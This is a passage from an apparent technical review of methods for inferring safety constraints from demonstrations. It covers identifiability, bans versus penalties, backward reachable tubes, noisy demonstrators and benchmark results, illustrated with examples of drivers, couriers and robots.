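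Each state–action pair has its own unknown cost, so the condition requires as many distinct demonstrator policies as there are pairs. Each policy must be optimal and reach the constraint's limit, and none can be a mixture of the others. A ten-by-ten grid with four moves per cell would need 400 policies.

The condition also requires every demonstrator to use every available state–action pair at least some of the time. Demonstrators can meet this requirement under a soft constraint, which allows some costly steps, but not under a hard one. If a friend never tosses a plate, the frequency of tossing is zero, so the cost of tossing drops out of the equation.

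Their second result is weaker but easier to achieve. It assumes that the demonstrated tasks and future tasks come at random from the same distribution, and it requires the constraint to work well only on average over those tasks. The number of tasks it needs is on the order of

(2T/ε)² × ln(|F| / δ)

where |F| is the number of candidate constraints, ε is the permitted error in a candidate's estimated cost gap over a run, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With enough tasks and rounds, the learned policies nearly match the demonstrators in both safety and reward, averaged over tasks.

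With 1,000 candidates, the inequality in the proof requires about 2,100 tasks to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 per step with 95 per cent confidence. With a million candidates, it requires about 3,500. The number of states doesn't appear in the inequality, because the constraint needs to be right only in places where the robot's going there would help it do these tasks. Ten tasks are far too few for the guarantee to apply, so only the experiment supports the maze result.

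An average can also hide a serious failure on a rare task. If a robot always breaks a plate during one type of chore, which makes up 1% of all its chores, and never breaks one otherwise, it breaks only 0.01 plates per chore on average. The guarantee also doesn't cover tasks outside the distribution, so it wouldn't apply if someone asked a robot that learned from cooking and washing up to help move house.

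### Treating everything untried as unsafe

Kim and colleagues need to know the reward for every task, but recordings of traffic seldom include each driver's destination or preferences. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid the need for rewards by treating as safe only what lies between demonstrated behaviours. They describe each demonstrator by average features, such as speed and position, and assume that the unknown costs are weighted sums of these features. If policies π₁ and π₂ both keep their expected cost J within a limit ξ, so does any mixture of them:

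λ J(π₁) + (1 − λ) J(π₂) ≤ ξ, for any λ between 0 and 1

Suppose speed is the only feature, and two safe drivers average 60 and 90 km/h. An average of 75 must then be safe too. The learner treats an average of 100 as unsafe, and also an average of 50, because there could be a minimum speed. With more features, the safe set consists of every policy whose average features are a weighted average of the demonstrators'.

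Every policy in this set is safe if the demonstrators obeyed the constraints and the features are accurate, even if the demonstrators were poor at their tasks. Lindner and colleagues also prove that the set can't be made larger without losing this guarantee, because for any policy outside it, there are some rewards and constraints under which all the demonstrations are optimal and that policy is unsafe. Demonstrations alone therefore can't establish that an untried policy outside the set is safe. A learner that allows more policies has to rely on something else, such as a known reward or a restricted list of candidates.

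They also show that a learner can't always replace a shared constraint with a shared penalty, even if it knows the rewards. Suppose a rule allows couriers to use a shortcut on at most half of their trips. One courier gains 5 points from each use and another gains 10, and both use it exactly half the time. If a penalty for each use replaced the rule, the first courier would be willing to use the shortcut half the time only if the penalty were exactly 5, and the second only if it were exactly 10, so no single penalty fits both. A penalty could replace a total ban, since any penalty above 10 would keep both couriers away. Kim and colleagues reply that the result doesn't apply to their method, because it scales the learned constraint separately for each task.

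Lindner and colleagues tested their method on ten-by-ten grids with limits on how often an agent could visit certain cells. The method always returned safe policies, even when the goals or the effects of actions changed. The baselines that learned rewards or penalties did not always do so, including one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards.

A driving simulation partly answers Kim and colleagues' objection that such a learner may do badly on a new task. The demonstrators only turned left or right at a junction, and the learner then had to go straight on. It did so safely and performed well because its limits applied to average features rather than whole routes. But high rewards in these driving tests required about 200 demonstrations. When the safe set was small, the optimiser sometimes failed to find a policy within it, and the car defaulted to standing still before the junction.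 The objection is therefore strongest when the demonstrations' coverage is low.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes that demonstrators fall into several types, each with its own unknown preferences, and that all of them obey the same hard constraints. The method estimates the preferences and constraints together. Its candidate constraints are the states that no demonstrator of any type visited, so a single visit by anyone removes a state from the candidates. People with different aims can thus provide the variety that Kim and colleagues get from different tasks.

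### Asking for informative demonstrations

A learner that can request demonstrations need not wait for a useful one to turn up. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose where each new demonstration should start and end. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Use the optimality conditions to find points where existing demonstrations press against the unknown constraint, and estimate which way the boundary faces there.
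2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate of the constraint at each point and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Draw several plausible constraints from it.
3. On the boundary of each plausible constraint, find the most uncertain point.
4. Pick a start and a goal so that the shortest permitted route between them should touch the true boundary near that point, and ask for a demonstration.

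For an obstacle that bulges outwards, this usually means a start and a goal on opposite sides of the bulge. Anyone free to walk straight across would do so, so q, the chance that a demonstrator would take the avoided action if no rule forbade it, is close to 1. A detour is then strong evidence of a constraint, and a straight walk shows that the ground is permitted.

Qiu and colleagues compared this method with using demonstrations between random starts and goals. The table gives the share of sampled points that each approach correctly classified as permitted or forbidden.

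| Simulated system | Chosen starts and goals | Random starts and goals |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first region | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second region | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third region | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter | 99.19% | 94.23% |
| Point mass in three dimensions | 99.14% | 97.24% |

Most points are easy to classify, so even a large reduction in errors raises accuracy only slightly. For the quadcopter, the error rate fell from 5.8 to 0.8 per cent. In the unicycle tests, the random approach made most of its extra errors near the boundaries, where a robot taking the shortest route would often travel. The advantage was much smaller for a point mass avoiding a box in two dimensions, where accuracy was 97.6 per cent against 96.9. The researchers also reported better results with a seven-joint robot arm, both simulated and real, but gave no accuracy figures for it.

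A computer generated the simulated demonstrations by minimising distance under the true constraint. People would do this less reliably. The method could also choose an unsafe start or goal, since it required only a 55 per cent estimated probability of safety in most of the searches and accepted 30 per cent in one. A human demonstrator would need to be able to refuse unsafe choices.

### Exploring the environment

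*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) studies a learner that explores the environment itself. In each state it visits, the learner records where its action leads and what the demonstrator would do in that state. Access to the demonstrator's action in every visited state is a strong assumption, because ordinary recordings cover only the states the demonstrator chose to enter.

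Yue and colleagues' learner asses each untried action by its advantage, which is how much more reward the demonstrator would get by taking the action once and then carrying on as usual. Under a hard constraint, an action receives a positive cost only if the demonstrator never takes it and its advantage is positive. Walking into the hall would gain nothing, so it counts as permitted, whereas Lindner and colleagues would forbid it unless the resulting behaviour fell within their safe set. Yue and colleagues' choice avoids spurious constraints but may miss real ones.

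They propose two ways to explore. BEAR sends the learner where the estimated costs are most uncertain. PCSE considers only policies that might be optimal, so it wastes less time on places no sensible policy would go. BEAR's upper bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of state–action pairs and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error roughly quadruples the bound. Small forgone gains also raise the bound. When the smallest nonzero advantage is small compared with the possible rewards, halving it has about the same effect.

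Yue and colleagues compared both methods with four standard exploration strategies on four grids, where 5 per cent of moves were random. All six strategies eventually reached similar performance, but PCSE needed the fewest samples. PCSE also found constraints in a maze with continuous positions. But exploration can be harmful. For example, a robot has to throw a plate to observe what the demonstrator would do with one in mid-air. PCSE limits the estimated cost of its exploration, but the limit is loose at first, when the estimates are poor.

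On two of the four grids, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones. The learner found the forbidden cells that would have offered a better route, but missed those that did not affect the demonstrator's best route. More exploration under the same reward would not reveal the missing cells, but a demonstration with a different goal might, if the best route to that goal would otherwise pass through them.

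## Prohibition, price and inability

A demonstrator may avoid an act because a rule forbids it, because its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, or because they can't do it safely or at all. More demonstrations of the same task by the same person won't show which reason applies. The reason starts to matter when a machine with a different task or body has to decide whether to do the act.

In Scobee and Sastry's car example, a learner that records the legal speed limit and the engine's acceleration limit in the same way can still predict how the same car will drive on the same road. But a sports car that inherits both constraints should keep the speed limit of 100 km/h and drop the acceleration limit of 4 m/s², and the learned set doesn't distinguish the legal limit from the engine's.

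Price can lead to the same demonstrations. The driver in the earlier example prefers 120 km/h, with reward −(v − 120)², but drives at 100. This could be because the speed limit is 100, because the car can't go any faster, or because the price of fuel lowers the reward by 40 points for each km/h of speed. With the fuel price included, the total reward is −(v − 120)² − 40v, which is highest at v = 100. The table shows the speed that each explanation predicts when circumstances change.

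| Explanation | Driver in a hurry, who prefers 140 | Same driver, road with no limit | Same driver, faster car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of 100 | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Fuel costs 40 points per km/h | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Car can't exceed 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 |

Each change raises the speed under only one explanation, so a learner that saw all three could identify the reason.

If the learner already knows the car's limits, it can exclude them from the constraints it infers. A model that includes the real engine gives a driver no chance of accelerating at more than 4 m/s², so q is zero and the absence of such acceleration is not evidence of a further constraint. Scobee and Sastry distinguish two kinds of starting model. A generic model covers many cars, so the constraints a learner adds to it mix the car's limits with the rules of the road. A baseline model describes one system at an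 earlier time, so new constraints represent changes since then, but a change could be a worn engine as easily as a new speed limit.

### Penalties and bans

Suppose a courier pays a fixed penalty of 10 points, such as a toll, each time they use a shortcut. If the shortcut saves 5 points' worth of time, the courier avoids it, just as they would under a ban. If it saves 50, the courier pays the toll and gains 40 points overall, while a courier under a ban still takes the longer route.

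In the noisily optimal model with β = 1, a courier who faces the toll takes a shortcut worth 5 on only 0.7 per cent of trips. Ten trips without the shortcut are therefore only 1.07 times as likely under a ban as under a toll. If the shortcut is worth 50, a single trip without it is more than 10¹⁷ times as likely under a ban. High stakes therefore help the learner distinguish a ban from a price more than a large number of recordings does.

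If the courier always makes the best choice, refusing a gain of 30 shows that the penalty is at least 30, and accepting a gain of 50 shows that it is at most 50. But refusals alone never set an upper limit on the penalty. A learner that infers a ban from them is extrapolating to gains that nobody has offered the courier.

Confusing a ban with a penalty can do harm in either direction. A robot ambulance that mistakes a toll for a ban will take a longer route even with a patient on board. A kitchen robot that treats a ban on breaking plates as a penalty of 10 points per plate will break one whenever that gains it more than 10 points.

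### When a constraint can become a penalty

The standard way to solve a constrained problem does turn the constraint into a penalty. As before, let J(π, f) be the expected total of f under policy π. The agent maximises J(π, r) while keeping J(π, c) within a budget ε. The Lagrangian moves the budget into the objective:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of J(π, r) − λ [J(π, c) − ε]

The multiplier λ is a price per unit of cost. If the policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive and the outer minimisation raises λ. If the policy stays well within the budget, λ falls towards zero. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that this problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. An agent that knows the right multiplier λ* can therefore treat r − λ*c as its reward and ignore the constraint.

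The proof requires at least one policy that stays strictly within the budget. No policy can do that when the budget is zero, because costs are never negative. But if there are finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty weight λ still has the same effect as a hard constraint. If each use of the shortcut has a cost of 1, λ has to exceed 5 when the shortcut saves 5 points, and 50 when it saves 50.

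The right multiplier thus depends on the task and the environment. A ban behaves like a penalty that changes with the stakes, so one penalty can't always replace a constraint that several tasks share, as Lindner and colleagues proved.

### Learning the penalty directly

An inverse learner chooses the cost function itself, and this can make the multiplier redundant. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the game that Kim and colleagues proposed, which contains three nested searches:

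max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

Here π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The learner wants a cost and a multiplier under which no other policy does better than the demonstrator's.

Suppose that whenever c is a candidate cost function, so is λc for every λ ≥ 0. Searching over c then covers every product λc, so the learner can fix λ at 1 without loss. The two remaining searches, for a penalty and for a policy, together amount to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known. Hugessen and colleagues also prove a stronger result for costs and rewards that are weighted sums of the same features.

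Whether the condition holds depends on how the designer represents the cost. A neural network with unlimited outputs can meet it. A classifier with outputs between 0 and 1, like the one Anwar and colleagues used, can't meet it, because doubling an output of 0.8 gives 1.6, which is out of range. But without an upper limit, Kim and colleagues' convergence guarantee no longer applies, because it requires a bounded set of candidates. Hugessen and colleagues reply that the guarantee often doesn't cover large neural networks anyway.

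They tested the idea on five simulated robots from an existing benchmark, where most of the constraints restrict the robot's position along one axis. They compared it with an implementation of Anwar and colleagues' loop and trained each method five times per robot. They measured the reward a robot earned before its first violation and the share of episodes with any violation, and summarised each measure with four statistics, including the mean and the median.

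A basic version of inverse reinforcement learning had significantly fewer violations than the loop on three of the four statistics. It generally earned more reward too, but not always significantly more. An improved version was significantly better on all four statistics for reward and on three for violations. Most of the improvement came from penalising any cost that the network assigned to demonstrated behaviour. The improved version also estimated future reward and future cost with separate networks, and regularly reset part of the training, which helped only slightly.

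These results show that the simpler method can compete, but they don't establish that dropping the multiplier caused the improvement. Hugessen and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the one in the loop, and the loop performed poorly when they rebuilt it with their algorithm. Results also varied widely between training runs. On two of the five robots, the confidence intervals of the new versions and the loop overlapped on both measures. Hugessen and colleagues don't claim that their approach is always better.

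A more basic limit is that they tested each robot on the task it had learned from. The stakes in that test are the same as in the demonstrations, as if the courier were tested only on shortcuts worth 5, so a penalty that is just large enough works as well as a ban.

### When the stakes change

Liu and colleagues give an example in which the rewards change. One route earns 10 points but passes through a state that the demonstrator avoids, and another earns 9. A learner can explain the demonstrator's choice with a ban on that state or with a penalty of more than 1 point, say 1.5. In a new environment, the second route earns only 8. An agent under the ban still takes it, but an agent with the penalty goes through the avoided state because the first route is worth 8.5 after the penalty.

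Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this example into a formal reply to Hugessen and colleagues. For hard constraints, they prove that a learned cost function keeps the agent out of any place where breaking the rule would have increased its reward in both the old and the new environment. They also derive conditions under which higher rewards or different dynamics outweigh a learned penalty. For soft constraints, the cost function also loses its guarantee, though it still performs better than a penalty when rewards change.

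They then compared the two approaches on four small grids. In the original grids, the agent moved at random 5 per cent of the time and earned 1 point at the goal. In the new grids, it moved at random 10 per cent of the time and the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 or 15 points. Agents that carried over the penalties entered forbidden cells, while those that carried over the cost functions learned to avoid them and earned rewards that approached the expert's.

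The penalties' one advantage was that the learner found them faster in the original grids. Yue and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of samples each approach needs, and the limit for constraints is higher by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The extra samples go into estimating how much reward the demonstrator gave up.

Hugessen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They advise designers to learn the function as a penalty but reuse it as a constraint, with a new multiplier for each task. Liu and colleagues doubt that this saves any work, because a learner has to know λ* to get c back from λ*c. Their doubt is justified for soft constraints. If the learner has 3c instead of c, a budget of one broken plate a year allows only a third of a plate. For a hard constraint the scale doesn't matter, because a total of zero stays zero when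 multiplied by three.

The grid experiment is therefore evidence against applying a learned constraint as a penalty, but it does not show whether a designer could learn a constraint as a penalty and then enforce it as a ban. That conversion needs some care, because a network may assign a tiny penalty to a permitted state. The tiny penalty would hardly affect a penalised agent, but a ban on every state with a penalty above zero would rule that state out completely.

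### The failure set and the backward reachable tube

Liu and colleagues describe the ban in their example as independent of the environment's dynamics. That is true of a ban on one fixed state, but the set of states a learner recovers may depend on how the demonstrator's vehicle moves. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show how this happens in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*.

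Their example is a driver who has to cross a forest without hitting a tree. The failure set F contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as the car touching the tree. The backward reachable tube, BRT(F), also contains states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but the driver can no longer be sure of avoiding F. In symbols,

safe set = { s : some policy starting from s never enters F, whatever the disturbances }

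BRT(F) = every state outside the safe set

where disturbances are influences the driver doesn't control, such as wind.

The difference can be large. Suppose a lorry is driving straight towards a wall. At speed v and braking deceleration a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 50 metres at 20 m/s and 4 m/s². The failure set contains only contact with the wall, but the tube contains every combination of speed and distance from which the lorry can't stop in time, including 20 m/s at 40 metres. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop from 20 m/s in 25 metres, so the same state is safe for the car.

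Qadri and colleagues prove that two demonstrators with the same goal have identical best policies if one must stay out of F and the other must stay out of the whole tube. The first never enters the tube because that would lead to F, and the second never enters F because F is part of the tube.

A learner therefore can't tell from safe recordings whether the lorry driver's rule is "don't hit the wall" or "never do 20 m/s within 50 metres of the wall". Both rules predict the same behaviour, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 however long the learner watches. Only the first is a rule someone made. The rest of the tube exists because the lorry can't brake hard enough to avoid the wall.

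The proof treats failure as certain once the demonstrator is inside the tube, but under the definition it is certain only if the disturbances are as bad as possible. If the disturbances are mild, a driver willing to take the risk might cross part of the tube without hitting anything. The lemma therefore fits a demonstrator who insists on being safe under every possible disturbance.

### What the learner recovers

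The lemma shows that F and its tube are indistinguishable, but not which of them a learner will pick. Qadri and colleagues answer this with a theorem about one round of an idealised learner:

1. With no constraint yet, the learner trains a policy that seeks reward but also acts partly at random, so it visits every state with some probability.
2. It fits the best possible classifier between the states this policy visits and those the demonstrator visits. The classifier gives state s a score of ln [ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s)], where ρ_L and ρ_E are how often the learner and the demonstrator visit it.
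3. It forbids every state with an infinite score.

The score is infinite wherever the demonstrator never goes. The demonstrator never enters the tube, so the learner forbids all of it. If the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube, the learned constraint is exactly the tube.

That last condition means 100 per cent coverage of the safe states. In the theorem it holds because the demonstrator acts partly at random, which Qadri and colleagues admit is hard to guarantee in practice. With several tasks, the demonstrators only need to cover the safe states between them. The trivial solution of banning everything untried is therefore right only in the case the theorem describes. When coverage is lower, the learner forbids the tube and any safe states that nobody visited.

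### The agile car and the sluggish car

Qadri and colleagues checked the theory with a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. The state consisted of the car's position and heading. The car had a basic forward speed of 0.6, and wind could push it at up to 0.6 in each direction. An agile version of the car could change its speed by up to 1.5 either way and turn at up to 1.5, while a sluggish version had limits of 0.7 for both.

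The agile car can reverse at 0.9, faster than the wind can push it. But the sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so the wind can carry it into an obstacle straight ahead.

For each version, the researchers trained demonstrators that were given the obstacle's location, and collected about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals. They then ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task method for five rounds. They found the true tubes by solving the equations of motion numerically on a grid with 200 points in each of the three dimensions.

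The true tube was larger for the sluggish car, and so was the learned constraint, which resembled the tube in both cases. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to limited coverage, since some parts of the safe region were rarely visited even with 200 tasks. They suggest that researchers had overlooked the effect because most tests of these methods use agile systems, whose tube is almost the same as the failure set.

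The evidence comes from only one obstacle and a state of three numbers, but it supports a result that the researchers also proved. They didn't train any vehicle on another's constraint, so their conclusions about transferring a constraint to a different vehicle rest only on the definitions.

### Moving a constraint to another body

If the learner's own vehicle moves like the demonstrator's, the tube is more useful than the failure set. It already includes the braking distance, so the learner has fewer policies to search. Engineers normally need the failure set to compute a tube, but constraint learning approximates the tube from safe recordings alone. Qadri and colleagues compare the failure set to a reward function and the tube to a value function, which makes it easy to choose good actions but is tied to particular dynamics.

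The inherited constraint is too strict when the new vehicle is more agile. A car that inherits the lorry's constraint must stay 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, although it can stop in 25. It obeys the real rule but gives up reward unnecessarily. If its task requires it to be between 25 and 50 metres from the wall at that speed, no policy can both complete the task and satisfy the constraint.

This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' result, which guarantees that a transferred ban keeps an agent out of certain places but not that those places are dangerous for the new agent. Their guarantee of near-optimal reward in a new environment requires more assumptions, including similar dynamics and a minimum frequency of visits to every permitted state.

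Conversely, a very agile demonstrator reveals something close to the failure set. By the same lemma, a sluggish vehicle can use this set without losing reward, as long as it plans ahead and accounts for its own braking limits. If it only checked whether its next step was permitted, it would brake too late to avoid the wall.

Qadri and colleagues' definitions suggest that a constraint from a moderately agile vehicle would not over-restrict a sluggish one, although they also expect it to. A car's tube is smaller than a lorry's and lies inside it. A lorry that can always stop before the wall never enters its own tube, so it never enters the car's either, and obeying the car's constraint doesn't restrict the lorry any further.

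### Combining several bodies

Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set by collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint for each, and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. This intersection keeps the failure set, which lies inside every tube, and removes any margin that only one system needs. They leave this to future work and report no experiment with it.

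The braking example shows what the intersection could achieve with perfect constraints. Combining the lorry's 50 metres with the car's 25 gives 25, and adding more lorries would not reduce it further. When one vehicle is more agile in every respect, the intersection is that vehicle's tube. Variety helps more if one vehicle brakes well and another steers well, because each can escape from states that trap the other.

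Intersecting imperfect constraints can also remove real prohibitions, as taking the lowest output could have done in Kim and colleagues' maze. If each of five learned constraints independently misses a certain dangerous state 5 per cent of the time, their intersection misses it about 23 per cent of the time.

Reward learning offers a precedent. Yue and colleagues cite work from 2021 and 2022 that recovers a reward shared by several experts, provided that the experts' dynamics differ enough in a precise mathematical sense. These differences help separate what the experts want from what they can do.

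Qadri and colleagues also suggest describing the constraint with features that don't depend on the dynamics. In the lane with the wall, a learner that considers only position would see the lorry drive slowly to within a metre of the wall, and would conclude that only the wall is off limits. Each vehicle would then calculate its own stopping distance. But the designer has to know in advance whether speed is part of the rule, as it is on a road with a speed limit.

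## Imperfect demonstrators and selective recordings

The methods described so far work best with a demonstrator who knows the options, wants what the learner thinks they want, and always follows the rule. They also need recordings that leave out nothing important. People and recordings often fall short, which can cause the learner to miss real rules or infer rules that don't exist.

### Options the demonstrator didn't consider

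The courier in the three-route example took the street on all ten trips, and the learner concluded that something forbade the courtyard. But the courier may not have known about the courtyard. A courier choosing only between the street and the park would take the street on 98 per cent of trips, even with no rule against the courtyard.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) names this kind of error in its title. A learner misspecifies the choice set when it assumes a person chose from a different set of options than the one they had. The table shows how much that assumption matters for the courier.

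| Options the learner assumes | Chance of the street on the first trip, with no ban | Likelihood ratio for a ban on the courtyard after ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| Courtyard, street and park | 0.119 | 1.5 billion |
| Street and park only | 0.982 | 1 |
| 95% chance of all three, 5% chance of street and park only | 0.162 | 20 |

In the first row, the learner adds a spurious constraint with great confidence. In the second, the same ten trips give no evidence about the courtyard. In the third, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the courier doesn't know about the courtyard, which caps the ratio at 20. If the rule's probability was 1 per cent beforehand, it rises to about 17 per cent. The other 83 per cent is the probability that there is no rule and the courier has never heard of the courtyard.

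More trips by the same courier would not change these figures, but telling the courier about the courtyard would. If the courier then starts to use it, there was no strict rule against it. If the courier still takes the street on ten more trips, ignorance of the courtyard can't be the reason.

The opposite mistake can make the learner miss real rules. If the learner's map omits the courtyard, the learner predicts that nobody will cross it and infers nothing when nobody does. A robot that later finds the courtyard has learned no rule against entering it.

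### False beliefs and temptation

A learner can also infer what the demonstrator knows. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models a person by their preferences, their beliefs about the world, how noisy their choices are and how strongly they discount the future. The person chooses actions by the noisily optimal rule, but calculates expected reward from their own beliefs, which may be false. From a few recorded actions, the learner then uses Bayes' theorem to assign a probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs, choice noise and discounting.

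Their model of discounting multiplies the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets the person's impatience. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more than $100 in 30 days. The person therefore makes plans that they later abandon.

In one of their examples, Beth wants to eat at a vegetarian café. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, and she knows she would give in once she got close, so she takes a longer route. A constraint learner given only her goal would infer that the shorter route is forbidden, since she gave up the time it would have saved. Beth may well have her own rule about that street, but it would not apply to a robot she sends to fetch her lunch.

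Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain such routes, and found that what people already knew about the person changed how they explained much the same route. They told 120 participants that the person knew the area and showed them two earlier trips to the café. These participants rated explanations about temptation highest. Another 71 participants saw a single trip and knew nothing about what the person knew or liked. They more often wrote that the person didn't know about a closer shop, wrongly thought a noodle shop was open, or preferred the more distant place.

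The three leading explanations for each route were the same for the model and the participants, but this shows only that the model's inferences are similar to people's. The walkers were invented, so there was no true explanation to check those inferences against. The model also did not include the possibility that a rule closed a route, and adding it would provide another way to explain a detour.

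### Demonstrators who sometimes break the rule

Maximum-likelihood methods for hard constraints have to discard any ban that a demonstration violates. Suppose a courier who knows the courtyard is forbidden takes the street 99 times, then cuts through the courtyard once because he is late for a delivery. A model in which the courier breaks the ban on 1 per cent of trips makes these recordings about 10⁸⁸ times as likely as a model without the ban. A learner limited to hard constraints can't choose the first model, and the only ban it can still consider is the one on the park.

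A soft constraint can allow for such a lapse because it limits only the average cost. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, infer constraints of this kind by alternating between two steps:

1. Find the policy that earns the most task reward while its expected cost stays within the budget ε, and add it to a collection Π.
2. Choose the cost function that makes even the cheapest policy in the collection as costly as possible, while keeping the demonstrator's average cost within the budget.

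In symbols, the second step is

max over c of min over π in Π of J(π, c), subject to J(π_E, c) ≤ ε

where J(π, c) is the expected total cost of policy π, and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. A single bad recording only raises the demonstrator's average, so it doesn't rule the constraint out.

Gaurav and colleagues prove that this procedure ends with the demonstrator's policy if there are finitely many policies and no other policy earns exactly the same reward. Their proof uses a cost function proportional to the task reward. This amounts to a rule against earning more than the demonstrator did. Such a cost function can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour on the same task, so matching that behaviour doesn't show that the learner has found the real rule.

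The version they tested is simpler and lacks the guarantee, but it did well on four small simulated tasks. The mean squared error between the true constraint and the learned one was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for Anwar and colleagues' method. On one grid, they also made the agent slip at random. The error fell from 0.08 without slips to 0.02 when the agent slipped on 10 per cent of moves, because the slips took the demonstrator to more places. At 50 per cent, the error was 0.08 again.

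The designer must choose the budget in advance. On two grids, raising it from 0.99 to 5.99 made the learner assign high costs to more state–action pairs, although the true rule hadn't changed. Gaurav and colleagues also expect that if the demonstrators are clumsy, the method will find some other constraint under which the clumsy behaviour is optimal. For the commuter who takes a slow train out of habit, the method would infer a rule against taking the fast train.

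Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well several methods worked on simulated robots when 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations broke the rule. The trained robots broke the rule more often as the share of bad demonstrations rose. The alternating loop of Anwar and colleagues was the most robust, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80 per cent.

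These lapses came from random actions. People are more likely to break a rule when doing so benefits them, as the late courier did, which is when obeying it would have been the strongest evidence that the rule exists. Random errors are therefore probably an easier test than human errors.

### Reporting uncertainty about the constraint

A soft constraint allows for lapses, but it doesn't represent the learner's uncertainty about whether a rule exists. Gaurav and colleagues produce a single cost function with outputs between 0 and 1. An output of 0.5 means that a step uses half a unit of the budget, not that the step has a 50% chance of being forbidden.

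Bayesian methods keep a probability for every candidate. Suppose a friend always avoids a shortcut that crosses a lawn and then a carpet, and the learner is sure that at least one is forbidden. If each ban independently had a 10 per cent probability beforehand, the probabilities are now 47 per cent for a ban on the lawn alone, 47 per cent for the carpet alone and 5 per cent for both. A method that returns one best answer has to break the tie arbitrarily. A learner that keeps all three probabilities can avoid both surfaces, or ask. If it later sees the friend cross the lawn, it can conclude that the carpet is forbidden.

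Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown applied this idea in *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). According to Gaurav and colleagues, Bayesian researchers turned to distributions because demonstrations often can't identify the true constraint. They describe the 2021 method as the only earlier probabilistic one not restricted to a finite list of states and actions, and add that its constraints are not soft constraints in the sense of limits on average cost.

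Liu and colleagues' benchmark includes their own Bayesian method, VICRL. For each state–action pair, a neural network produces two numbers that define a Beta distribution over how permissible the pair is, from 0 to 1. The average is 0.5 whether both numbers are 2 or both are 20, but the standard deviation falls from 0.22, where almost any value is plausible, to 0.08. Training rewards fit to the demonstrations and penalizes distance from a starting distribution, and this penalty discourages unnecessary bans.

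The robot then has to satisfy every constraint sampled from these distributions, so uncertainty makes it more cautious. On four of five simulated robots, VICRL had a lower violation rate than the loop that learns a single constraint, but its rate was still 39 per cent for one robot and 59 per cent for another.

The learner assigns probabilities only to the explanations it considers. If it leaves out the possibility that the courier has never heard of the courtyard, ten trips along the street will still make it nearly certain that crossing the courtyard is banned.

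### Highway recordings without a known rule

Liu and colleagues also built a driving test from drone recordings of German motorways. They divided the recordings into 3,041 short scenes. In each scene, the agent controls one car while the others follow their recorded paths. The agent has to reach a destination in time without crashing or leaving the road.

The researchers imposed a maximum speed of 40 metres per second (144 km/h) or a minimum gap of 20 metres, and trained agents to demonstrate driving under these rules. They didn't use the recorded drivers as demonstrators because nobody knows which constraints those drivers obeyed, so there would have been nothing to compare the learned constraints with. The recordings show speeds and gaps but not the limits that drivers set themselves, which may depend on the weather, the traffic or social norms.

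The table gives the share of test runs with a violation and the average reward that the agent collected without breaking the rule.

| Method | Speed rule: violations | Speed rule: reward | Gap rule: violations | Gap rule: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty learned by imitation | 14% | −19.3 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Plain classifier | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Alternating loop | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
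| VICRL | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

The method with the fewest violations drove very badly, and the others broke the rule in about a quarter to two fifths of runs. Rewards fell further when the researchers imposed both rules together. The demonstrators were artificial and kept to one fixed numerical limit in all conditions, so these results don't show how well the methods would infer the changing limits of human drivers.

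Gaurav and colleagues also tested their method on the same traffic recordings. They compared methods by how many of the demonstrated combinations of speed and gap each one marked as costly, and did not report error relative to a true constraint. Their method marked fewer than the other methods, which is a good sign, but a constraint that permitted everything would have marked none and scored perfectly.

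Another difficulty is that the agent in the benchmark has information only about a limited region around its car. A human driver may slow down for a queue beyond that region, and a learner without that information may infer that the driver is slowing down to follow a rule.

### When the goal is also unknown

If the learner doesn't know the task reward either, it has to infer reward and constraint together. A walker who avoids water might dislike getting wet or be obeying a rule. A strong dislike makes wet routes so unlikely that a few dozen recordings look the same either way, as with the toll and the ban on the shortcut. Comparing people with different tastes can help. If a person who likes grass and a person who likes rocks both go out of their way to avoid the same water, a rule explains this better than their tastes for grass or rocks do, but a shared dislike of getting wet could also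 explain it.

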